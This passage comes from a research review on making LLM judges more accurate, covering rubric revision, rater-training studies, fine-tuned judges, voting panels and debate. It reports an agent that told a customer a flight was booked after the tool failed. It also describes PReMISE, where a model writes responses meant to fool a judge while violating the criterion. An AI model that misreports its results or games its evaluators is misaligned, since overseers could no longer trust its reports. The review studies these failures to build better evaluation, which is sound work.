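A developer can also derive the criteria from cases where the correct verdict is known. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, describe RubricForge, a method that revises a judge's rubric without changing the judge's parameters. The judge first applies a general rubric to trajectories with known outcomes. A language model then reads the rubric, the trajectories that the judge got wrong and their true outcomes, and proposes a new rubric. The new rubric has to describe visible evidence of success or failure, not the outcomes of particular cases. After many rounds, the method keeps the rubric that agrees best with the outcomes of a separate set of trajectories.

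The researchers tested it with Qwen2.5 7B as both the agent and the judge. For tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, they used 85 trajectories to propose rubrics, 26 to choose among them and 62 to test the chosen rubric. No task appeared in more than one set. The final rubric had five criteria: the agent authenticated the customer, verified the order, fulfilled the request with the customer's confirmation, used its tools without errors and communicated clearly.

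Only 10 of the 62 test trajectories had succeeded. The table also includes a judge that used the original rubric with four labelled examples.

| Rubric | Failures passed, of 52 | Successes passed, of 10 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 9 | 2 | 72.6% |
| General rubric with four examples | 17 | 3 | 61.3% |
| Rewritten rubric | 6 | 2 | 77.4% |

The rewritten rubric reduced the false acceptance rate from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is a reduction of a third, or three trajectories, although the abstract describes it as roughly half. In one of the three, the booking tool returned an error because the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The judge using the general rubric passed this trajectory, and the judge using the rewritten rubric failed it.

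The judge with the new rubric gave three more correct verdicts, too few to show that the rubric is better (p = 0.248). Both judges missed eight of the ten successes. Even with the new rubric, only two of the eight trajectories that the judge passed had succeeded, and a judge that failed every trajectory would have been right 83.9% of the time. When the researchers removed one criterion at a time, the judge got clearly worse only without the criterion about fulfilling the request, and even then its accuracy fell by the equivalent of one trajectory.

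The results on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, were weaker still. The new rubric reduced false acceptances from 23 to 22 of 47 failures. It ranked the purchases slightly better (a Spearman correlation of .410 against .370), but its scores were slightly further from the true ones. The method is sensible and produces a rubric that people can read and edit. We do not yet know whether it works with a stronger judge and several hundred test trajectories.

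Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, repaired rubrics by looking for ways to cheat them. One language model read a criterion and wrote a response meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scored the response, and another model, without seeing the score, decided whether it was a genuine answer or a trick. A vague criterion such as "helpful, factual and clear" can reward a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return a product when the policy allows 30.

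The researchers then had a model edit the criteria using a fixed set of changes. It could cap the score when a certain fault was present, specify what the judge should not reward, or add an example of work that looks good but does not deserve a high score. The share of attempts that fooled the judge fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha went from .531 to .519). The rubrics on which judges agreed most were not the ones that made them hardest to fool, so measuring agreement would not have revealed the weakness.

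The added examples resemble the low anchors of a BARS, except that they target mistakes a judge is likely to make. An example for the coding agent might describe a confident report that quotes the output of tests run before the final edit. Roy and colleagues tested the examples on chatbot replies rather than trajectories, and they combined them with other edits, so they did not measure the gain from the examples alone.

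## Rater training and its counterparts for models

Roy and colleagues added examples to warn a judge about work that looks better than it is. Personnel psychologists tried similar warnings on people by teaching raters about their own likely errors, but the results were disappointing. They had more success when they taught raters a shared standard and let them practise applying it. A developer can try either approach on a model by putting warnings or worked examples in its prompt. The developer can also fine-tune the model, adjusting its parameters through further training on human ratings.

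### Warning people about rating errors

Error training teaches raters about leniency, halo and similar errors and tells them to avoid these errors. In a workshop that Latham, Wexley and Pursell developed in 1975, trainees rated a person shown on videotape, compared their scores and discussed how to avoid each error. Such training often reduced the signs of error. But in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, Stamoulis (1990) counts only three studies published before 1981 that also checked accuracy, and accuracy did not improve in any of them.

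In one of the three studies, Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that trained raters gave lower scores and showed less halo but were less accurate than untrained raters. They attributed this to trainees learning a new pattern for filling in the form rather than a better way of judging work. For example, if an employee is good at everything, lowering a few scores to avoid halo makes the ratings less accurate.

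*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) compared error training with training aimed directly at accuracy. The study randomly assigned 108 students to four groups, three of which had a 90-minute training session. The students then rated six managers from Borman's videotapes on five dimensions, from 1 to 7. Those in accuracy training had studied the scales, practised on two other tapes and learned how close their ratings were to the experts'. The table's last column shows how far the correlations between a student's scores on different dimensions, after a standard transformation, exceeded the true correlations.

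| Training | Average distance from expert scores | Leniency | Excess correlation between dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | +0.27 | 0.50 |
| Error training | 1.22 | +0.38 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Both | 1.06 | −0.03 | 0.11 |

Error training removed nearly all the excess halo, but it did not bring the ratings significantly closer to the experts' or make them less lenient. Accuracy training left most of the halo, but it cut the distance from the expert scores by almost a third and removed the leniency.

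Pulakos also measured how well each student's ratings followed the experts' from one manager to another. On this measure, error training did help, raising the typical correlation from about .68 to .77. Accuracy training raised it to .84, but combining the two raised it only to .77. The combined course covered both subjects in the same 90 minutes, so lack of time may explain the lower correlation. But several students said they had deliberately spread out their ratings to "avoid the errors" when they would have preferred to rate some managers more evenly.

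### A session of frame-of-reference training

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as a replacement for error training. Its purpose is to give all raters the same idea of what good, average and poor work looks like. As Stamoulis describes it, a session has five steps:

1. The trainees read a job description and discuss the duties and qualifications that matter for the job.
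2. They read short accounts of three employees, whose work is outstanding, average and unsatisfactory.
3. They rate each employee on scales with behavioural examples and write down their reasons.
4. The trainer gives the correct ratings and explains which behaviours justify them.
5. The group discusses any gaps between its ratings and the correct ones.

In the fourth step, for example, a trainee might learn that the 6 they gave a manager for developing a subordinate should have been a 3. On Pulakos's scale, a 7 requires something like a specific development plan with dates for follow-up meetings, and this manager offered only general encouragement. The trainee also learns what evidence would have justified the higher score.

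Bernardin and Buckley intended the training for raters whose standards differed from the organisation's, since other raters would learn little from it. Stamoulis tested this by comparing raters who had unusual standards with raters who had ordinary ones. The training improved accuracy, but Stamoulis found no evidence that raters with unusual standards gained more.

### How much the training helps

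Woehr and Huffcutt pooled the early studies of rater training in *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994). Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by .83 standard deviations in that review, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). In *Rater training revisited* (2012), Roch, Woehr and colleagues included more than four times as many studies and found a smaller gain of .50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a gain of that size would make the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

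Roch and colleagues found that training produced one of its largest gains on Borman's measure of differential accuracy, which depends on how well a rater tells employees apart and is not affected by a constant shift in scores. The pooled results are therefore stronger evidence that training improves ranking than that it corrects severity.

It is also unclear which part of the training makes it effective. In several early studies, only the frame-of-reference group practised and received feedback, and its session was sometimes longer. The experiment in *Rater training* separated these elements and used a stricter control group. Practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback strengthened the effect. The teaching content increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

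Bernardin and Pence's 1980 study fits this result. One group of raters spent 45 minutes discussing the job's dimensions and examples of good and bad performance, without practice or feedback. They were more accurate than raters who had received error training, but no better than those with no training.

Evidence from real workplaces is much weaker, because most studies use students who rate strangers on videotape. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues studied 42 employees, most of them managers or professionals, and trained 28 of them, but these employees too rated a fictional office worker in a video. One group took a course combining four kinds of training, including error training. A month later, the average gap between their task performance ratings and expert scores had fallen from 0.7 to 0.2 points on a nine-point scale. In the untrained group, it fell from 1.1 to 0.9. The results of a shorter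 course based on frame-of-reference training did not differ clearly from those of no training. The researchers grouped people by when they were available, and the group that took the combined course was already the most accurate before training.

Clinical examiners rate real people, with some consequence for those people's training. Studies conflict on whether training the examiners makes their ratings more accurate. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physical therapists to training or to studying the rubric alone. The trained therapists agreed better with the correct scores, both immediately and at follow-up. But *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a 2014 trial by Weitz and colleagues with 21 physicians, in which a 90-minute workshop made those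 who attended harsher but had no measurable effect on their accuracy.

### Warnings in a judge's prompt

Telling a model judge to be strict resembles error training, because it pushes scores in one direction without defining what any score means. Song and colleagues' judges gave lower scores when told to be strict, but they already scored slightly below people on average, so the instruction probably moved them further from the human scores.

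Lowering an overly generous judge's scores does not necessarily make them more accurate. Suppose a judge overrates poor work by one point and rates good work correctly, and half of the work is poor. Its average bias is +0.5. If an instruction to be strict lowers every score by half a point, the average bias disappears. But the judge still overrates poor work by half a point and now underrates good work by half a point, so the average size of the error is still 0.5. A developer who tracked only the average bias would miss that the scores were no more accurate than before.

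Instructions aimed at other biases have also had limited effects. Hu and colleagues told models to consider only the stated criterion, which amounts to a warning about the halo effect, but this did little to stop the models from confusing criteria. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt mostly replaced false acceptances with false rejections, which changed the bias but left accuracy almost the same.

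Andrade and colleagues' two-step method worked better. The judge first writes down what success would involve, which gives it a standard. This makes the method closer to frame-of-reference training than to a warning, although nobody checks the judge's standard against an expert's.

### Thirty-three judges and one scale

The two main counterparts of frame-of-reference training are worked examples with human scores and fine-tuning on human ratings. Lyu and Thompson examined both in October 2026 with O\*NET-BENCH, which they built from a survey by Mertens and colleagues. In the survey, American workers gave 45,796 ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations, such as summarising a legal case. The tasks came from O\*NET, a US database of occupations.

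The workers answered the question "Overall, how would a manager view this response?" on a nine-point scale with a written description of each point. A 1 meant the response needed complete rework, a 4 meant it needed major edits, a 7 meant it was just good enough to use without edits, and a 9 meant it was of superior quality without edits. Lyu and Thompson counted 7 or more as acceptable. They used 36,649 ratings for training and 4,501 for the main test, with different tasks and workers in each set.

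The 33 judge set-ups used seven models, alone or in combination, with different prompts and settings. The table shows six of them. To test how well the judges ranked responses, Lyu and Thompson took pairs of responses to the same task that had received different scores from workers. A judge earned one point for putting a pair in the same order as the workers, half a point for a tie and nothing for the reverse order, so guessing would average 50%.

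| Judge | Average difference from workers | Responses accepted | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −1.09 | 47.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.12 | 78.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.91 | 97.9% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, fine-tuned | +1.21 | 89.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, fine-tuned, with examples and joint rating | −0.65 | 51.0% | 65.8% |

The judges' prompts all contained the same description of every grade, but this was not enough to give them a common standard. Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges' estimates of this share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86% of responses lower than the worker did. Llama gave nearly everything an 8. GPT-OSS had almost the right average, but its scores bunched near the pass mark, so its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points too high.

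As with the essay judges, lenient human ratings could explain some of the apparent harshness but not the differences between judges. Only one worker rated each response, and that worker had to guess how a manager would see it.

The errors also affected conclusions about whole occupations. Workers accepted most of the sampled responses in 68.7% of 307 occupations, while Opus did so in only one. GPT-OSS did barely better than a rule that called every occupation acceptable: it disagreed with the workers' majority in 30.9% of occupations, and the rule would have disagreed in 31.3%.

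Even at ranking, the best judge with nearly complete results scored only 1.5 points higher than a simple statistical model that predicted ratings from the words in a response, without using a language model. The statistical model scored 64.3%. It had the advantage of learning from all 36,649 training ratings, and its predictions may partly reflect which AI system wrote each response.

Lyu and Thompson also simulated choosing a judge on half of the test tasks and using it on the other half. When they chose the judge with the best ranking score, its acceptance rate was wrong by 10.5 percentage points on average. When they chose the judge with the most accurate acceptance rate, the error fell to 5.8 points, and its ranking score was only 1.8 points lower. Choosing the judge with the smallest average bias was the worst option, because this rule always selected GPT-OSS. The researchers had already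 examined these judges on the same data, so the figures are only a guide to what would happen elsewhere.

### Worked examples

Some prompts included a task from the same occupation, or a related one if necessary, with all its responses and their ratings. The judge was instructed to use these ratings to calibrate its scores. Lyu and Thompson tested the original Qwen3.5 9B with and without these examples, rating responses either individually or together, to separate the effects of the examples and of joint rating. When responses were rated together, there were usually five, all to the same task.

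| Prompt | Average difference from workers | Responses accepted | Correlation with workers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, no examples | −1.09 | 47.6% | .109 |
| One response, examples | −2.01 | 31.5% | .138 |
| Joint rating, no examples | −1.61 | 38.1% | .191 |
| Joint rating, examples | −1.58 | 36.0% | .219 |

The examples slightly improved the ranking in both formats. But when the judge rated one response at a time, the examples also lowered its ratings, which were already too harsh, by almost a point. The same thing happened on a separate set of 4,646 ratings, where the average difference went from −1.07 to −1.99. With joint rating, the examples barely changed the average.

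This is nearly the opposite of the result for physics essays, where marked examples brought the judges' scores closer to the human marks without clearly improving how the judges ranked the essays. The quality of the examples may explain the difference. Frame-of-reference training uses scores that experts agree on and explains them, while each rating in these examples came from one worker and had no explanation. A low rating from an unusually harsh worker could have pulled the judge's other scores down, as some low-scored reference answers did in Li, Dou and colleagues' tests. Lyu and Thompson did not vary the quality of the examples, so this is a guess.

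Examples show the judge the right scores, but they also leave out the practice that seems to matter most for people, which is scoring the work first and then finding out how far off the score was.

### Fine-tuning on workers' ratings

Fine-tuning is closer to practice with feedback, because the training procedure compares the model's predictions with the human ratings and adjusts its parameters to make those ratings more likely. Lyu and Thompson fine-tuned two versions of a Qwen3.5 9B judge, one with a single pass through the 36,649 training ratings and the other with two passes.

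The fine-tuning made the judge too lenient instead of too severe. The original Qwen3.5 9B scored responses 1.09 points too low, while the version trained on two passes through the ratings scored them 1.21 points too high. That version accepted 89.8% of responses, giving each of them an 8 or a 9, and never gave a 7. The other fine-tuned version was just as lenient.

The way the judge picks its score may explain this. Workers gave an 8 or a 9 about half the time, and 9 was their most common rating, but some much lower ratings brought their average down to 6.92. Suppose 30% of workers give a certain kind of response a 9, 25% an 8, 15% a 7, 15% a 5 and 15% a 3, for an average of 6.95. A judge that has learned these proportions perfectly but always writes the most likely score will write 9 every time. Lyu and Thompson ran the judge with a setting that favours the most likely output, and its scores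 fit this pattern, but they did not separate the setting's effect from that of fine-tuning.

It is less clear whether the judge ranked responses better. When it rated one response at a time, its ratings had a correlation of .214 with workers' ratings, compared with .109 for the original model. When the models were given examples and rated responses together, the correlations were .263 and .219, respectively. But Lyu and Thompson conclude that their comparisons at matched settings do not establish an improvement in ranking. In Hu and colleagues' earlier tests, Prometheus, a model trained for judging, confused criteria more than GPT-4 did.

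### Better ranking, worse averages

The fine-tuned judge ranked responses better when it received worked examples and rated several responses together, but its average scores for whole tasks and occupations agreed less with the workers' averages. Lyu and Thompson specified the direction and minimum size of each effect in advance, then repeated the comparison on the 4,646 ratings they had set aside. All three effects met those criteria. The table gives correlations with the workers' scores.

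| Level of comparison | Main test, one response | Main test, examples and joint rating | Replication, one response | Replication, examples and joint rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual responses | .214 | .263 | .216 | .250 |
| Task averages | .215 | .096 | .241 | .129 |
| Occupation averages | .254 | .087 | .201 | .093 |

The joint prompt told the judge to rate each response relative to the others, which can remove information about how good the responses to a task are overall. Suppose workers score three responses to an easy task 9, 8 and 7, and three responses to a hard task 5, 4 and 3. A judge that only compares responses within a task might score them 8, 6 and 4 both times. It ranks the responses in the same order as the workers, but both tasks average 6, so its scores don't show that the AI systems did better on the easy one.

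When the judge rated responses one at a time, differences between tasks accounted for 29.5% of the variation in its scores, and differences between the AI systems that had written the responses accounted for 13.2%. With examples and joint rating, the share from tasks fell to 11.8% and the share from AI systems rose to 34.6%.

The design cannot show how much the examples contributed to this reversal, because the new prompt also presented the responses together and replaced a 35-question survey form with the single question about the manager's view. The judge had been fine-tuned on the survey form, so the new format was unfamiliar to it.

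The tests with the original Qwen3.5 9B isolate the effect of the examples, but they don't separate joint rating from the shorter form. Joint rating and the shorter form together improved the ranking more than the examples did, and the effects on task and occupation averages were small and inconsistent. With the full change of prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS also ranked responses better, but their averages did not clearly get worse. Only the two fine-tuned versions of Qwen showed the reversal, so it is not a general effect of examples or joint rating.

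The workers' averages are also a noisy standard. When the researchers split the workers in each occupation into two groups, the groups' averages hardly agreed, with a corrected reliability of .093. Under the usual assumptions, this would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about .30 with the occupation averages. The judge's original correlation of .254 was therefore close to the limit, and the fall to .087 was large.

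Lyu and Thompson reassigned the scores from one-at-a-time rating within each task to match the order from joint rating. This raised the correlation for individual responses from .214 to .228 and left every task and occupation average unchanged. The method requires the judge to rate every response twice, and it keeps the original scores' bias of +1.21 points.

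## Calibration meetings and panels of judges

Training gives raters a common standard before they score anyone. Many companies also hold calibration meetings after scoring, where managers compare and adjust their ratings. Developers have built two rough equivalents for model judges. One is a panel that votes without communicating, and the other is a panel that discusses the work before settling on a score.

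### From provisional to final ratings

SF Magazine's *Employee appraisals and the calibration process* describes the procedure at one company. Supervisors first gave their employees provisional ratings. The company grouped similar employees into bonus pools, and a separate committee, whose members were usually one level above the supervisors, reviewed each pool. The committee agreed on what each grade required, went through all the ratings and changed any that seemed too high or too low. Supervisors could then share the final ratings with their employees.

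Elsewhere, the supervisors attend and defend their own ratings. The University of Colorado's *Performance Calibration* advises that participants must feel open to challenge and debate. Suppose the manager who gave Carla a 4 because they are alike has to justify it to colleagues, and one of them replies that an employee on another team got a 2 for similar results. The manager can then offer evidence that the others haven't seen or lower the rating. A good meeting therefore both pools information and aligns standards.

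### Less leniency, more bunching

Demeré, Sedatole and Woods (2019), in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, analysed the records of a large multinational organisation. Its committees changed 25% of ratings, and reductions were more frequent and larger than increases. The committees tended to lower ratings from supervisors who had scored above the average and raise ratings from those who had scored below it. This made supervisors' ratings more consistent with one another and reduced leniency, but it also increased central tendency.

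Consistent ratings are not necessarily accurate. If one team's ratings average 4 and another's average 3, a committee can bring both averages to 3.5. This corrects the ratings if the first team's supervisor was lenient, but it hides a real difference if the first team was better.

Speer, Tenbrink and Schwendeman (2019), in *Let's Talk it Out*, provide some evidence on accuracy from two field studies, in which ratings correlated more strongly with other measures of performance after calibration meetings. The managers had discussed those measures in the meetings, which may explain the improvement, although most companies would want ratings to reflect them.

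Meetings also give managers a chance to use their influence. Bol, de Aguiar and Lill (2019), in *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings*, found that supervisors used meetings with their peers strategically, and that influence helped determine which employees gained or lost. An online experiment, *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias*, suggests that supervisors may give more lenient provisional ratings when they expect a committee of peers to review them, perhaps because they expect the committee to lower the ratings.

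Supervisors learn only partly from corrections. In *Why Managers Shouldn't Have the Final Say in Performance Reviews*, Demeré and colleagues report that supervisors whose ratings the committee had lowered gave lower ratings in the next period, but by less than the full adjustment. A company can add a stronger incentive by tying supervisors' own ratings and promotions to how they rate their subordinates, as in the professional service firm that Grabner, Künneke and Moers (2020) studied in *How Calibration Committees Can Mitigate Performance Evaluation Bias*.

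Reviewers who agree within one meeting may not agree with those in another. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, four panels of experienced reviewers discussed the same applications for US medical research grants. Their discussions of how to use the scoring scale influenced how much scores varied within and between panels.

### Three judges and two voting rules

Judges on a voting panel do not see each other's verdicts, so a persuasive colleague cannot sway them. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for such panels. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias towards its own members' output and cost less than a seventh as much.

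How much a panel helps depends on its voting rule and on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each pass 40% of failed work and 95% of good work. A majority rule passes work if at least two judges approve it, and a unanimity rule requires all three.

| | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Failed work passed, independent errors | 35% | 6% |
| Failed work passed, identical errors | 40% | 40% |
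| Good work passed, independent errors | 99% | 86% |
| Good work passed, identical errors | 95% | 95% |

If the judges' errors are independent, all three pass a failure 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, and exactly two pass it 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 28.8% of the time. A majority vote passes 35.2% of failures, only slightly fewer than the 40% a single judge would pass. Requiring unanimity lowers this to 6.4%, but it rejects 14% of the good work. If the judges always make the same mistakes, neither rule improves on a single judge.

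In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested both rules with three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The models had to accept or reject short factual claims without looking anything up. Half the claims were true, and the researchers made the rest false by changing a number or a name.

| Change to the false claims | Voting rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
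| Number | Majority | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Number | Unanimity | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| Name | Majority | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Name | Unanimity | 3.5% | 39.4% |

In the test with changed numbers, requiring all three judges to agree halved the false acceptances but also more than halved the share of true claims accepted. The judges often made the same errors. Of the changed numbers that GPT-4o could recognise as false, 15.9% were accepted by all three judges, about three times the share expected if their errors were independent.

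Giving the judges better evidence helped more than making the vote stricter. When the same judges received a trusted reference text for each claim, their majority vote accepted every true claim and no false ones. This test was easy because each false claim's reference directly contradicted it. Without references, a panel of larger models accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims. Zhou and Lin then had the panel check the claims it had accepted against full abstracts, and it accepted only 2 of the false ones.

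Poor references can lead a panel to reject true claims. When a simple search program supplied the evidence for scientific claims, the small panel's false acceptance rate fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims it accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%.

Unanimity produces a similar trade-off on code. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had panels of one to six open-weight models judge 492 database queries, and checked the verdicts by running each query on ten test databases. Some single judges passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios also passed nearly all the correct queries, but still passed just under 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five passed far fewer wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones. Panels of the same size differed considerably, so a developer has to test the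 particular combination of models.

### What an extra vote is worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much independent information a set of correlated votes contains:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the panel is worth k votes, and if r is 1, it is worth one. The result describes how much averaging reduces random variation, but it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

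*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

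The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. This is consistent with Verga and colleagues, since a panel can outperform one particular large judge and still do worse than its own best member. Finding the best member requires examples with known answers.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, rather than the expected rate of about 0.02%. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other pairs. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports similar results for seven judges of code. The panel wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct code when one judge's vote could change the result, and 7.5% otherwise.

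Using different developers' models did little to make errors independent. The highest correlation in Kohli's panel, .60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to .456. Some of the correlation comes from hard or ambiguous cases that many raters get wrong, since ten human answers counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes by the same formula.

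Newer and stronger judges also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of .56, so the three votes counted as only 1.4 independent votes.

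Adding weaker but different judges sometimes helps. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open-weight ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On the same comparisons, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the trio's. On a set of safety comparisons, it did better than the trio, 71.3% against 68.0%.

Choosing panel members carefully seems to bring small gains. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two votes. When they replaced up to two of the most accurate judges in panels of five or seven with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge.

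Averaging scores cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, just as voting could not correct the mistakes shared by Pombal and colleagues' committee. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored other models' diagnoses, and their averaged scores were consistently stricter than those of expert panels.

Shared errors can also make a comparison between two agents look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, the developer has 1,000 votes but only 100 separate cases. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, a difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when every vote was treated as independent, but in 52% when each pair was treated as one observation.

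### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

Voting works especially poorly when nearly every judge is lenient. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*. Fourteen models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether every comment, including its own, was valid. A comment was invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

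Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found between 86.5% and 95.4% of them valid. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but also accepted over 75% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid ones.

Overall accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that recognises 96% of valid comments and 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, less often than a judge that passed every comment, which would be right 92.5% of the time.

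The researchers estimated what share of a model's comments was valid. The worst estimate by a single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points, and the worst by majority vote was off by 14.8. Missing or unusable verdicts, which made up 9.7% of the data, caused much of the majority's error because a comment counted as invalid unless at least eight judges passed it. After the researchers repaired many of these verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

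Jain and colleagues recommend a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the fourteen judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. Its largest error was 2.8 points, and missing verdicts hardly affected it.

The veto is better at estimating a model's overall quality than at finding its mistakes. Suppose 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid. At the reported rates, the veto would catch about 23 of them and pass 52. It would also reject about 42 valid comments, because it accepts only 95.5% of valid ones. The estimated share of valid comments would be 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%, because the two kinds of error mostly cancel out. But a teacher who used the veto to screen feedback would still show students more than two thirds of the invalid comments, and most of the comments it removed would be valid.

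The researchers derived the threshold of four from the same human labels they used to measure the error, so it may work less well elsewhere. They reduced the error further by correcting the judges' verdicts using human labels.

### Judges that discuss the work

A vote leaves out the judges' reasons, which managers in a calibration meeting would compare. Some model panels also compare reasons. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes CodeVisionary, in which each agent writes its own score and reasons before the agents negotiate a common score.

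ChatEval, an early system from 2024, gave agents different roles and had them debate the quality of an answer. According to the survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), this improved correlation with human judgements by roughly 10% to 16% over a single agent.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether debate reduces bias. A judge scored two answers, a critic challenged the verdict, and the judge could then revise it. The researchers repeated the process after altering something that should not affect the result, such as the order of the answers. The table shows how often a judge based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the same verdict in both orders.

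| Critic | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Qwen model | 77.2% | 69.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.2% | 62.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |

Debate also made this judge's verdicts less consistent when the researchers lengthened an answer, claimed that most people preferred one of the answers, or told the judge to work through the task first. Most of the drop in consistency came in the first round, and later rounds reversed little of it.

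Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure counts any changed verdict, so a debate that only added randomness would also lower it. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which may have made good verdicts easier to overturn. Debate might work better if the critic were rewarded for evidence rather than disagreement.

*SLMJury* measured accuracy directly and also found that debate did harm. Every combination of small models that debated was 0.69% to 3.29% less accurate than its strongest member alone.

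A judge's verdict can change when it sees another judge's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers showed judges a random score and presented it as an earlier judge's rating of the work. The random score influenced the new ratings. A developer who wants judges to exchange reasons should therefore collect each judge's score first.

Ma and colleagues had better results with a "meta-judge", a model that reads several independent judgements without debating them. It was about as biased as a single judge when it chose one of the judgements, but bias fell more substantially when it wrote its own verdict.

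Judges can also reach a common standard without discussion if the developer clarifies the parts of the rubric they disagree on. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite only the most disputed rubric criteria, without using human scores. On one of three datasets, the judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change (rank correlation changed by −0.007). On the other two, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

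## Correcting scores with a sample marked by people

Han and Kim's rewritten rubrics did not bring judges closer to experts. A developer who has some expert scores can use them more directly, by measuring how far the judge's scores are from them and adjusting its other scores accordingly. This correction leaves the judge and its prompt unchanged, but it requires a sample of work that both the judge and people have scored.

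### Shifting and stretching a scale

Exam boards face a similar problem when a new version of a test turns out to be easier than the old one. They solve it by equating, which converts scores on the new version into equivalent scores on the old one. For example, if the same group of students averages 72 on the old version and 77 on the new one, the new version is 5 points easier on average, and equating corrects for that difference. Kolen (1988) explains the main methods in *Traditional Equating Methodology*.

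- Mean equating subtracts the difference of 5 points from every new score, so a 70 becomes a 65.
- Linear equating also matches the spread of the scores. If the standard deviations are 9 on the old version and 10 on the new, the conversion is 0.9 × score + 2.7. An 87 loses 6 points and becomes an 81, while a 67 loses only 4 and becomes a 63.
- Equipercentile equating matches the whole distribution, by treating scores as equal if they have the same rank in the group. On two versions of an American college-entrance maths test, a 20 on one and a 17 on the other both fell just below the middle of the group, so a 20 converts to a 17. This method usually needs a larger sample.

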